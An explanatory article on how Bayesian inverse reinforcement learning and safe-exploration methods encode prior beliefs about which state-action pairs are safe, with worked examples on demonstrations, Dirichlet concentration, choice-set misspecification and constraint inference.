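# Prior beliefs about safe actions in Bayesian reward learning and safe exploration

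## What is a prior over safe state-action pairs?

A prior over safe state-action pairs is a learning system's initial probability distribution, before it has seen any data, over which actions lead to harm in which situations. It matters when engineers want a machine to learn a task without damaging itself or its surroundings, and most of all when the machine reaches a situation that its training did not cover.

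In *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*, Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021) simulated a ground robot learning to drive from a person in a village with grass, asphalt and mud. The person steered the robot around a part of the village without mud, keeping almost entirely to the asphalt, and the robot then had to find its own way in places with mud. The recorded drives contain plenty of evidence that asphalt is better than grass but none about mud, so what the robot does at the edge of the mud depends on an assumption its designers built in earlier, perhaps without noticing. Ellis and colleagues point out that a common learning method with no explicit prior leaves the value of an unseen terrain at whatever number the programmer used to initialise it.

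### States, actions and beliefs

Researchers usually describe such a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), in which a program called the agent chooses actions. An MDP has a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the current state and action, not on the earlier history. A state-action pair, written (s, a), is one state together with one action available in it, such as "at the edge of the mud, drive forward". Safety often depends on both the state and the action. For example, an agent at the top of a cliff can stand still without harm but can't safely step forward.

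A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, sometimes with a random element. The reward function assigns a number to each state or state-action pair. The return is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives after three steps adds 7.29 to the return. Reinforcement learning methods look for a policy with a high expected return, usually by trial and error. The reward is often a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties of a state such as its terrain, so a single weight for mud applies to every muddy state.

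A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and actions from a person or controller that can already do the task. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses demonstrations to infer the reward function that the demonstrator appears to be pursuing. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, so IRL needs more than the demonstrations to choose among them. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) mentions the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere, under which every policy is optimal. In Bayesian IRL, which *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir) proposed, a prior helps to choose among the reward functions. The method combines prior knowledge with the expert's actions to produce a probability distribution over reward functions.

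The combining follows Bayes' rule:

P(h | D) = P(D | h) P(h) / P(D)

Here h is a hypothesis about what is safe, D is the set of demonstrations, and P(h) is the prior. The likelihood, P(D | h), is the probability that the demonstrator would have behaved this way if h were true. The posterior, P(h | D), is the belief after the update, where "belief" is the field's usual word for a probability distribution of this kind. Suppose the prior gives a probability of 0.3 to the hypothesis that mud is harmful, and beliefs about mud are independent of beliefs about other terrains. A drive through streets without mud is equally likely whether or not mud is harmful, so the likelihoods cancel and the posterior is still 0.3. An unseen pair is one on which the demonstrations give no evidence, so its posterior equals its prior.

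### Why some knowledge has to come before the data

A robot that learns which actions are safe by trying them may make a mistake it cannot undo. Many reinforcement learning methods rely on the agent trying every action in every state repeatedly, as Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023) note in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*. These methods also tend to assume that the environment is ergodic, which means that some policy leads from any state to any other. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, describe this as a world where any mistake "can be forgiven eventually", and observe that most physical systems are not ergodic. A robot helicopter cannot recover by itself after a crash. A skier who drops into a valley with no lift may be unhurt but have no way back up. Exploration methods that favour rarely visited states will lead the agent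 to such places because they are unvisited.

García and Fernández (2012), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same problem as one of labelling. An agent that explores at random, with no prior knowledge, must enter an undesirable state before it can label that state undesirable. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, say an agent cannot keep every visited state safe without some prior knowledge, because it might then be unable to infer anything about one state's safety from that of its neighbour.

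Demonstrations are an obvious source of such knowledge. The abstract of *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that an expert's sense of what is dangerous is already in the data that the agent imitates, but that plain imitation needs expert trajectories for each new task. Even within one task, a teacher cannot demonstrate an action for every state when the states form a continuum. In a helicopter-hovering task, García and Fernández stored everything that a baseline controller did over 100 episodes, about 600,000 state-action pairs, and had the agent copy the action from the most similar stored state. The helicopter kept crashing. They attribute this to small errors in the copied actions, which added up until the helicopter was in states unlike any that had been stored.

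### Four places to put the prior

A designer can express a belief about safety in at least four ways, and the choice changes what "unsafe" means.

In IRL, the natural place for the prior is on the reward, either of each pair or of its features. Ellis and colleagues allowed each of their three terrains a weight of −2, −1, 0 or 1, so their prior is a list of probabilities for the 4³ = 64 possible sets of weights, which the demonstrations update. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) also puts the prior on reward weights but uses no demonstrations. Its evidence is a reward function that an engineer wrote for a robot she expected to meet grass and dirt, and the robot then meets lava. A reward function that penalises lava and one that ignores it produce the same behaviour in a training environment without lava, so both fit the evidence equally well and only the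 prior can distinguish them. When the prior is on rewards, an unsafe pair is one with a low reward, which a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh.

Scobee and Sastry argue that a requirement such as avoiding pedestrians is more naturally a constraint, which they define as a set of state-action pairs that are forbidden whatever reward they bring. Their example is a general model of cars with speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². On a particular road, the speed limit may rule out every state above 100 km/h, and a particular engine may rule out every acceleration above 4 m/s². The prior here is a distribution over sets of forbidden pairs. Scobee and Sastry make it uniform and use demonstrations to look for the most likely set. Papadimitriou, Brown and Anwar, in *Bayesian Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, instead use demonstrations to infer a probability distribution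 over constraints.

A yes/no constraint can also come from applying a threshold to a numerical score. Turchetta and colleagues assume that each state-action pair has an unknown safety score and is safe if that score reaches the threshold. Their prior on the score is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that makes similar states likely to have similar scores. The agent then updates this prior with its own noisy measurements, without demonstrations.

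Sometimes the agent can tell which states are unsafe but doesn't know which actions lead to them. Mitta and colleagues consider a robot that can sense nearby hazards but is unsure where each action will take it. They put the prior on the transition probabilities, with a separate distribution for each state-action pair, and update it from the agent's own moves, again without demonstrations. The risk of a pair is then the probability of entering an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps, assuming the agent then takes the actions it expects to be safest. Suppose an action has an estimated 0.2 chance of ending in an obstacle and a 0.8 chance of ending in a clear spot, where the safest next move carries a risk of 0.05. The two-step risk is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24.

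The remaining option is to start from a policy or a set of pairs that is already trusted. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, assume a cautious policy, perhaps learned in a simulator or from old data, that keeps expected harm within a budget under every model of the environment the designers initially consider plausible. The agent explores with a bolder policy and switches to the cautious one when its forecast of harm reaches the budget. Turchetta and colleagues add to their Gaussian process a starting set of pairs that are certain to be safe, which can be as small as one state with an action that leads back to it. García and Fernández call a state "known" if it lies within a set distance of a stored case. They assign every other state a risk of 1, and a baseline controller takes over there.

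A trusted policy or a starting set is a "prior" in a slightly loose sense, because it amounts to near-certainty about a small region rather than spreading probability over many hypotheses. The designer must still decide what to assume about the rest. García and Fernández make about the most pessimistic assumption possible by setting the risk of every unknown state to 1.

### Two meanings of "strong"

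A "strong" safety prior can mean one that assigns a high probability to harm, which depends on the prior mean, or one that takes a lot of data to shift, which depends on the prior concentration.

The Dirichlet distribution, which Mitta and colleagues use for transitions, separates the agent's estimate of risk from its confidence in that estimate because its parameters work like counts. If a state-action pair has only two possible outcomes, harm and no harm, with parameters α₁ and α₂, the agent starts as if it had already seen α₁ harmful outcomes and α₂ harmless ones. Each real observation adds one to the matching parameter. The mean probability of harm is m = α₁ / (α₁ + α₂). The total, α₀ = α₁ + α₂, is the concentration. The variance of the belief is m(1 − m) / (α₀ + 1), so a larger total gives a narrower belief around the same mean. The figures below are invented for illustration.

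| Prior counts (harm, no harm) | Mean probability of harm | Concentration | Mean after ten harmless tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 9 | 0.10 | 10 | 0.05 |
| 10, 90 | 0.10 | 100 | 0.09 |
| 9, 1 | 0.90 | 10 | 0.45 |
| 90, 10 | 0.90 | 100 | 0.82 |

A "strong" prior can mean one that changes little with new evidence, such as (10, 90), or one that makes damage very likely, such as (9, 1), which has a mean of 0.90. Ten harmless tries would bring the mean of (9, 1) below 0.5, but the agent may never try the action because the prior makes damage so likely.

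Reward priors rarely come with such counts, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a related number to weight the evidence. Their parameter β measures how good the engineer is at designing rewards, and in one of their approximations the robot proceeds as if it had received β demonstrations of the behaviour that her reward function produces. A larger β reduces the prior's influence on the robot's beliefs about grass and dirt, but not about lava, because none of the imaginary demonstrations involves lava.

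Any pair the agent has no data on keeps the mean the designer gave it, whatever the concentration, so the (9, 1) and (90, 10) priors both stay at 0.90. The two priors differ only in width, which matters if the agent acts more cautiously when its belief is wide.

Data about other pairs can help only if the prior links them. With a separate Dirichlet distribution for every pair, observing a transition from one pair doesn't change beliefs about any other. Moldovan and Abbeel consider it critical for safety to learn about a pair before visiting it, so they use a belief over transitions that is correlated across states. Turchetta and colleagues get the same benefit from a Gaussian process that assumes similar states have similar scores. Mitta and colleagues object that a related assumption in earlier work, that nearby states are about equally safe, may not always hold. It fails at a cliff edge,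 for example, so a prior that links pairs can also lead to false conclusions about pairs the agent hasn't visited.

### Ignorance and chance

A probability of harm can reflect two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance about how the world works, which more data can reduce. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the world itself, which remains however much the agent learns. Wendl and colleagues separate the two in their description of the environment, where the next state equals f(s, a) + ω. The function f is fixed but unknown, so the agent's uncertainty about it is epistemic and shrinks as observations come in. The term ω is random noise, which makes the uncertainty it adds aleatoric.

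Imagine two mountain ledges, each with a 10% chance of harm on the first crossing. On one, stones fall at random and hit one crossing in ten. The other is either rotten, in which case it gives way at once, or perfectly sound, and the prior probability that it is rotten is 0.1. For a single crossing there is nothing to choose between them. Over ten crossings the chance of harm on the stony ledge is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, about 65%, while on the other it is still 10%, since one safe crossing proves the ledge sound. (That risk can depend on how often an agent repeats an action is one ground on which Moldovan and Abbeel hold that safety belongs to whole policies and not to single pairs.)

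Mitta and colleagues warn that an agent that considers only expected risk may prefer an action whose estimated risk is low but based on very little evidence. They therefore estimate the variance of the risk as well as its mean, using the spread of the Dirichlet distributions, so that the agent can consider both how dangerous an action looks and how much it knows about that action.

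## How do demonstrations update beliefs about what is safe?

A recorded drive shows which way a person went but not why, so a learning system needs a model of how people choose before it can treat the drive as evidence about safety. In Bayesian IRL, each hypothesis is a complete reward function R, and the model of how people choose gives the likelihood of the recorded drive under R.

### How the demonstrator chooses

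The usual model compares actions by their Q-values. The optimal Q-value Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Ramachandran and Amir assumed that an expert tries to maximise total reward and is more likely to choose an action the higher its Q-value. Later papers usually write the probability like this:

P(a | s, R) = exp(βQ*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ*(s, b))

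The sum runs over every action b available in state s. This formula is the Boltzmann likelihood, and a demonstrator who chooses this way is called Boltzmann-rational. The parameter β measures how reliably the demonstrator chooses better actions. At β = 0, the demonstrator picks at random. If two actions have Q-values that differ by 2, the demonstrator takes the better one 88% of the time at β = 1 and 98% of the time at β = 2. Because β multiplies the Q-values, doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β, so a value of β means little unless we also know the scale of the rewards.

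Ramachandran and Amir also assumed that the expert follows one fixed policy throughout. Each recorded choice then counts as separate evidence once R is given, and the system can multiply the probabilities together:

P(R | D) ∝ P(R) × Π P(a | s, R)

The product runs over the state-action pairs in the demonstrations D. The formula uses ∝ ("proportional to") because it omits P(D), which is the same for every R.

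### The priors of 2007

The prior P(R) has to cover every state, including those that no demonstration reaches. Without other information, Ramachandran and Amir give each state's reward its own independent distribution. They suggest that a designer with no opinion use a uniform distribution between a minimum and a maximum reward, or, to avoid naming a maximum, an "improper" prior, which gives every possible reward the same weight and so does not add up to 1. For the many real problems where most states have negligible rewards, they recommend a Gaussian or Laplacian distribution centred on zero. For planning problems, where most states have low rewards and a few goal states have high ones, they propose a Beta distribution with peaks at both ends of the range.

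These shapes fit common tasks, but they carry little information about hazards. The Gaussian, the Laplacian, and the uniform prior over a symmetric range all have a mean of zero, so under any of them an unseen state is harmless on average. The Beta formula that Ramachandran and Amir give is symmetric, which makes a very high reward as likely as a very low one. A designer who thinks goals are rare would have to skew it.

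For adventure games, in which an agent looks for treasure in a dungeon with guards and traps, Ramachandran and Amir replaced the independent distributions with an Ising prior, a model from the physics of magnets that links the rewards of neighbouring states. One parameter sets how strongly neighbours influence each other. Another pushes all rewards up or down, and a designer could use it to express general pessimism.

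### Two routes

In an invented example, a road forks, and the short route crosses unfamiliar ground. The short route gives a return of −2 if the ground is safe and −12 if it is unsafe. The long route avoids that ground and always gives −4. A demonstrator with β = 1 takes the long route.

If the patch is safe, the long route is the worse choice, and the demonstrator takes it with probability e⁻⁴ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻²) = 0.119. If the patch is unsafe, that probability is e⁻⁴ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻¹²) = 0.9997. The demonstration therefore multiplies the odds that the patch is unsafe by 0.9997 / 0.119 = 8.4. A prior probability of 0.1 means odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. Multiplying by 8.4 gives odds of 0.93, which is a probability of 0.93 / 1.93 = 0.48.

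| Prior probability that the patch is unsafe | After one long-route demonstration | After two |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.89 |
| 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.99 |

An agent that believes the patch is unsafe with probability p expects a return of −2 − 10p from the short route. A risk-neutral agent therefore goes around the patch once p exceeds 0.2, while a risk-averse one would do so at a lower p. The agent needs two demonstrations to change its route if its prior is 0.01, but only one if its prior is 0.1.

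Ramachandran and Amir prove that a risk-neutral agent can plan with the mean of the posterior over rewards. Planning with the single most probable reward function can lead to a different choice. If the prior probability that the patch is unsafe is 0.1, the patch is still slightly more likely to be safe than unsafe after one demonstration, so an agent that planned with only the more probable hypothesis would drive across it. An agent that planned with the mean would avoid the short route, because its mean return is now −6.8, well below −4.

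Crossing the patch is much stronger evidence than avoiding it. A demonstrator crosses with probability 0.88 if the patch is safe and 0.0003 if it is unsafe, so one crossing multiplies the odds of safety by about 2,600. Outweighing one crossing would take four avoidances.

The agent also learns almost nothing from avoidance about how bad the harm would be, so its estimate of severity has to come from the prior. If an unsafe patch meant a return of −100 instead of −12, the demonstration would still multiply the odds by 8.4, because the demonstrator almost always goes round in either case. But the agent should then go round once p exceeds 0.02, and a single demonstration would be enough to pass that threshold even from a prior of 0.01.

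### What the demonstrator could have done

Both probabilities for the long route have the numerator e⁻⁴. They differ only in the short route's term in the denominator, so all of the evidence comes from the option the demonstrator turned down.

Now suppose that a fence had closed the short route. The long route is then the only term in the denominator, so its probability is 1 whether or not the patch is safe. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the posterior equals the prior however many drives are observed. The same is true if the demonstrator didn't know that the short route existed. The mud-free drives that Ellis and colleagues recorded are a similar case.

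Avoiding the short route is evidence of danger only if the demonstrator could have taken it and had a reason to. Suppose crossing an unsafe patch always returns 10 less than crossing a safe one, and only the return from a safe crossing varies. If a safe crossing returned 0, seeing the demonstrator take the long route would multiply the odds of danger by about 55. If it returned −4, the same as the long route, the factor would be 2. At −6, the short route would be the worse choice even on safe ground, and the factor would be only 1.1.

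A recording does not show which options the demonstrator considered, so the system has to assume them. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies what happens when this assumption is wrong. In the paper's example, a shopper notices only an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper, larger packet will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

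Freedman and colleagues also simulated a robot learning from demonstrations on 20 × 20 grids containing lava, with a uniform prior over two reward weights, one for lava and one for each step taken. In most randomised trials, the robot's wrong assumption about which options the person had considered made no difference to its performance. The worst losses came when the robot missed some of the person's options and assumed others that the person did not have, and the best option was among those it wrongly assumed. In a separate test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and so demonstrated a route through lava. The robot assumed that the person had also considered a route that avoided the lava but did not reach the goal. Freedman and colleagues report that the robot's beliefs about the rewards became badly wrong and that it performed worse.

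The two-route example shows why a mistake of this kind can be dangerous. If roadworks close the long route, the demonstrator has to cross the patch whether or not it is safe. An agent that doesn't know about the roadworks will multiply the odds that the patch is safe by 2,600, which lowers a prior probability of danger from 0.5 to 0.0004. The opposite mistake, reading a forced detour as a sign of danger, only makes the agent travel the extra length of the long route.

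### Misjudged reliability and habit

If the system assumes β = 2 when the true value is 1, it overrates the demonstrator's reliability. One long-route demonstration then multiplies the odds of danger by 56, which is enough to make an agent with a 0.01 prior probability of danger take the long route. In this case the error makes the agent more careful. But after one demonstration of crossing the patch, the same assumption gives odds of several million to one that the patch is safe, even though a careless demonstrator may have crossed by mistake.

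Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested wrong values of β on small simulated grids. They created demonstrators at four levels of reliability, from random to optimal, and ran their learner on each with all four values of β. With few demonstrations, the learner did best when it assumed the demonstrator was less reliable than it really was. In general, underestimating β slightly was better than overestimating it. They scored the learner on how much probability it gave to the best action compared with the demonstrator, not on how much harm it caused. Assuming a low β keeps the agent close to its prior, which is cautious only if the prior is cautious. In the two-route example, an agent with a prior of 0.01 that assumes β = 0.5 needs three demonstrations, instead of two, before it goes round.

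The system can also learn β from the demonstrations. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, do this by giving β its own prior. The two-route demonstration alone would be weak evidence about β, because taking the long route could mean either that the patch is dangerous or that the driver is careless. Choices between routes already known to be safe would be more informative. Villin and Dimitrakakis also propose a method that does not need the Boltzmann assumption. It first infers a distribution over the agents' policies and then works out which rewards could explain them.

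Habit is harder to correct for by collecting more data. Suppose there is an even chance that the demonstrator always takes the long route, whether or not the ground is dangerous, and otherwise chooses as before. One long-route drive then multiplies the odds of danger by 1.8 instead of 8.4. A prior of 0.1 rises to only 0.17, and the agent still crosses. More drives by the same person can never raise the total factor above 2, because a person with the habit would take the long route every time. The standard formula treats each drive as independent evidence, so ten drives would multiply the odds by about 1.7 billion. If ten different people each took the long route once, and each had the same even chance of having the habit, the odds would rise by a factor of about 330.

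A designer who suspects that the demonstrator acts out of habit can include this in the likelihood. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that Bayesian IRL works with many models of the demonstrator, each of which gives a different likelihood. In one of these models, the expert is rational apart from occasional lapses.

The demonstrators may also differ in what they want or can safely do. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) warns that fitting one reward function to a mixed group gives an average that represents none of its members. If the patch can bear a bicycle but not a truck, and the system pools drives by both, the pooled posterior will move towards "safe" once more than about 21% of the drives cross, because each crossing counts for much more than each avoidance.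 A truck that relies on this posterior will get stuck. The paper's remedy is a model that sorts demonstrators into groups without fixing the number of groups in advance.

### Computing the posterior

The two-route example has only two hypotheses, but a realistic problem has an unknown reward for every state or feature, so there are far too many reward functions to check one by one. Ramachandran and Amir used Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which explores the possibilities with a random walk. The program starts from some reward function and proposes a small change to it. It then scores both versions by multiplying the prior by the likelihood. If the new version scores at least as high, the program moves to it. Otherwise it moves with a probability equal to the new score divided by the old one. Over a long walk, the time spent near any reward function is proportional to its posterior probability.

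In the two-route example with a prior of 0.1, a walk between the two hypotheses would always accept a move from "unsafe" to "safe" and would accept the reverse move with probability 0.93. It would therefore spend 48% of its time at "unsafe", which matches the posterior in the table. In larger problems the walk produces a list of plausible reward functions that can differ greatly. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a person who places a vase in the centre of a table. The person may want it in the centre, anywhere on the table, or above a cup, and one demonstration fits all three.

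The method is slow because its likelihood depends on optimal Q-values, so the program must work out the best behaviour under each proposed reward function. Ramachandran and Amir reduced this computation by keeping the current best policy and revising it only when a proposed reward function made another policy better. The method was still too slow for tasks such as video games, where finding a good policy for a single reward function can take hours.

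Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, avoided the problem by changing the evidence. Their method, Bayesian reward extrapolation (Bayesian REX), learns from rankings of whole demonstrations. The probability that a person prefers trajectory j to trajectory i is:

P(j preferred to i) = exp(βR(j)) / (exp(βR(i)) + exp(βR(j)))

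R(i) and R(j) are the total rewards of the two trajectories, so the program only has to add up rewards along recorded paths. To speed this up further, Brown and colleagues first trained a neural network to summarise the game screen as a short list of features, and the walk then changed only the weights on those features. With 66 rankings, it produced 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop, whereas the older approach needed more than ten hours on a graphics processor (GPU) for one sample.

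Rankings also show which options the person considered, because both trajectories are on record. In the two-route example, ranking a long trip above a short one gives the same factor of 8.4, with no doubt about whether the short route was open. But somebody has to record or simulate a crossing first. Bayesian REX is also faster but not always more accurate. In small gridworlds, Brown and colleagues found that standard Bayesian IRL did significantly better when it had more than five optimal demonstrations and the rankings had to be generated automatically by placing random behaviour below the demonstrations. Bayesian REX did better when the demonstrations were flawed but ranked.

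A different shortcut keeps ordinary demonstrations and reverses the calculation. Going from rewards to Q-values means solving the whole planning problem, but going from Q-values to rewards takes one step:

R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ × (expected value of the best Q-value in the next state)

For example, if entering a patch has a Q-value of −12 and the best option afterwards is worth −5, then with γ = 0.9 the reward for entering is −12 + 4.5 = −7.5. ValueWalk, the method in *Walking the Values*, runs its random walk over Q-values and calculates the rewards as it goes. Q-based variational IRL (QVIRL), the 2026 method, assumes that the posterior over Q-values is roughly Gaussian and, instead of running a random walk, trains a model to find the best-fitting means, variances and correlations.

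Bajgar and colleagues compared QVIRL and AVRIL, an earlier variational method, with 5,000 ValueWalk samples on 100 random 8 × 8 gridworlds, each with five short demonstrations. Distance is the average gap between a method's posterior and ValueWalk's, and coverage is the share of true rewards that fell inside the method's 90% intervals.

| Method | Distance from the ValueWalk posterior | Coverage of 90% intervals |
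|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 0 (reference) | 88.8% |
| QVIRL | 0.486 | 90.1% |
| AVRIL | 1.704 | 52.1% |

AVRIL's intervals were far too narrow, so an agent relying on them would be overconfident about which states are harmful. QVIRL trained in 2 to 15 minutes on one processor core in every environment except the Atari games, where training on a GPU took about 90 minutes for Pong and seven hours for Space Invaders.

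The coverage figures depend on a favourable set-up. Bajgar and colleagues gave QVIRL the correct β and drew the true rewards from QVIRL's prior, except that they turned some high-reward states into end points. The result shows that QVIRL computes the posterior accurately when the assumptions hold, but a wrong prior would still produce a wrong posterior. A wrong prior matters most in states the demonstrations didn't reach, and they reached at most 25 of the 64 states in each gridworld.

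In continuous environments, QVIRL also needs data from outside the demonstrations, such as the learner's own attempts at the task, to keep its beliefs about other states tied to the prior. The designer must also choose a number, λ, that sets the weight of the prior relative to the demonstrations during training, whereas Bayes' rule fixes that weight in the small gridworlds. A higher λ makes the same demonstrations change the agent's beliefs less, much as a more concentrated prior would.

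## Can safe actions be inferred as constraints rather than as rewards?

In the two-route example, the learner explained a driver's detour by giving the avoided patch a low reward. It could instead assume that the driver wants to arrive quickly and that some rule kept the driver off the patch. This approach is called inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL). The designer supplies the reward, and the learner infers which state-action pairs are forbidden.

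Avoidance is almost equally strong evidence whether the unknown is a reward or a constraint. Under a ban the long route is the only one left, so its probability is 1 instead of 0.9997, and one long-route drive still multiplies the odds of a ban by 8.4. The two approaches differ when a driver crosses. When the unknown was the reward, one crossing multiplied the odds of safety by about 2,600. Under a strict ban a crossing is impossible, so a single crossing, even by a careless driver, reduces the probability of a ban to zero.

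Demonstrations alone can't identify both the reward and the constraints, because many combinations of the two produce the same trajectories. A driver who avoids a particular area, for example, may dislike it or may be obeying a rule. The reward therefore has to come from another source, and *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) gives this ambiguity as its reason for assuming a known reward.

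### The most likely set of constraints

Under the uniform prior that Scobee and Sastry use, the most probable set of forbidden pairs is the one that makes the demonstrations D most likely:

P(D | C) = Π exp(R(ξ)) / Z(C)

The product runs over the demonstrated trajectories ξ, and R(ξ) is a trajectory's total reward. Z(C) is the sum of exp(R) over every trajectory that the constraint set C permits. If any demonstration breaks C, the likelihood is zero. The demonstrations fix the numerator, so the only way to raise the likelihood is to make Z(C) smaller by forbidding high-reward trajectories that nobody took.

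Without some limit this goes too far. As Scobee and Sastry point out, if every possible set of pairs is a candidate, the best-scoring set always forbids everything that nobody demonstrated (which makes an agent repeat the demonstrator's long routes). They therefore consider only bans on a single state, action or feature, and add them one at a time:

1. Use the known reward to predict how often a demonstrator would follow each trajectory under the constraints found so far.
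2. For each candidate that no demonstration violates, add up the probability of all the trajectories that touch it at least once.
3. Forbid the candidate with the largest total.
4. Repeat until the next constraint would improve the fit by no more than a set threshold.

They measure the fit by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the predicted distribution of trajectories matches the observed one. In an invented example, the fork in the road has two additional routes. The return is −2 for crossing the patch, −3 for driving through a yard, −4 for the long road and −7 for a very long detour. Every recorded driver takes the long road.

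| Forbidden so far | Predicted probability of the long road | KL divergence | Improvement from the last ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.09 | 2.41 | – |
| Patch | 0.27 | 1.33 | 1.09 |
| Patch, yard | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.28 |
| Patch, yard, detour | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

With a threshold of 0.1, the method forbids the patch and the yard, then stops adding constraints. It still allows the detour, because drivers would rarely have chosen it anyway.

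Adding constraints one at a time can miss the best combination, but Scobee and Sastry prove a limit on the loss. After two rounds, the chosen constraints rule out at least 75% as much probability as the best pair would. This guaranteed share falls towards 63% as the number of rounds grows.

The threshold partly replaces a prior. An improvement of 0.1 in KL divergence means that the log-likelihood rises by 0.1 per demonstration, so a new constraint must make the data 2.7 times as likely with ten demonstrations and about 22,000 times as likely with 100. A prior that gave each ban a probability of 0.1 would require a factor of 9 in both cases. The fixed threshold is therefore lenient when data are scarce, which is when false bans are easiest to make.

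Scobee and Sastry tested the method on a 9 × 9 grid where the reward favoured short paths. From 100 simulated demonstrations, it correctly identified a forbidden feature, a forbidden action and forbidden states. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because an agent heading for the bottom-right corner would hardly ever make that move. It inferred more false bans when the threshold was lower and fewer when it had more demonstrations. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, its predictions matched the recorded behaviour closely even though many of the inferred bans were false.

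Scobee and Sastry also analysed the paths of 16 volunteers who had walked around an obstacle on the floor. They had already learned the reward from people crossing the same space when it was empty, so only the obstacle remained to be inferred. The method detected an obstacle in the middle, but it missed some of the obstacle's squares and wrongly marked three squares. The squares it found were enough to make visits to the rest of the obstacle unlikely.

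### A probability for each pair

The single best set of constraints doesn't show how probable the other sets were. *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown, 2022) proposes Bayesian inverse constraint reinforcement learning (BICRL), which uses demonstrations to infer a posterior distribution over possible sets of constraints. The probability that a particular state-action pair is forbidden is the sum of the posterior probabilities of all the sets that contain it. The share of posterior samples that contain the pair estimates this probability.

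Suppose the long road is known to be open and each of the other three routes is independently forbidden with a prior probability of either 0.5 or 0.1. Using 0.5 for each route gives a uniform prior over the eight possible sets of forbidden routes.

| Route | Prior 0.5, one drive | Prior 0.5, ten drives | Prior 0.1, one drive | Prior 0.1, ten drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.86 | >0.99 | 0.29 | >0.99 |
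| Yard | 0.75 | >0.99 | 0.17 | >0.99 |
| Detour | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Ten drives settle the question for the patch and the yard under either prior, but the detour's probability stays close to the prior the designer chose. Scobee and Sastry's method would leave the detour off its list of bans, so an agent that assumes the list is complete will treat the detour as allowed. The Bayesian posterior of 0.62 or 0.15, depending on the prior, shows that the drives have hardly tested the detour.

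According to Papadimitriou and colleagues, BICRL can also learn from partial trajectories and even unconnected state-action pairs, and it can handle imperfect demonstrators and random transitions. By contrast, Scobee and Sastry's likelihood is exact only when actions have deterministic outcomes, and their method needs demonstrations that never violate the constraint. Papadimitriou and colleagues report that BICRL inferred constraints more accurately than earlier methods and so led to safer policies. An agent can also use the posterior to decide which demonstrations to ask for next. For large environments, they add a hierarchical version that infers constraints in separate regions and then combines them.

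*Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) later replaced plain demonstrations with ranked groups of demonstrations. This saves computation, much as Bayesian REX did for rewards, because the program no longer has to calculate a new policy at each step. It also lets the method distinguish serious violations from minor ones.

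Three routes give eight possible sets, but 50 candidate constraints give about 10¹⁵, so exact calculation over sets soon becomes impossible. Variational methods replace the true posterior with a simpler distribution that a program can fit by training. Variational ICRL (VICRL) uses a Beta distribution for each state-action pair to describe the learner's belief about the probability that the pair is allowed. The Beta is the two-outcome case of the Dirichlet, so its two parameters again act like counts of evidence for and against the pair being allowed.

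### Asking for a level of confidence

Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024) report in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that earlier methods fitted such a distribution but used only its mean. They object that the mean is not guaranteed to be as strict as the true constraint. The mean also doesn't show how concentrated the distribution is. For example, a Beta distribution with parameters 9 (allowed) and 1 (forbidden) has the same mean, 0.90, as the more concentrated one with parameters 90 and 10.

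Their method takes a confidence level from the user and uses a low quantile of the distribution instead of the mean. For 90% confidence, this is the value that the true probability exceeds with probability 0.9, which is about 0.77 for the (9, 1) distribution and 0.86 for (90, 10). The constraint is therefore stricter when there are few demonstrations and relaxes as more accumulate.

Subramanian and colleagues apply this to whole trajectories. In their example of a car changing lanes, the unknown is the fraction of people who would judge the manoeuvre safe. A neural network compares the manoeuvre with each expert trajectory, and each comparison adds a fractional count for or against it. They train the network so that an agent obeying the resulting constraint would be likely to produce the expert's trajectories.

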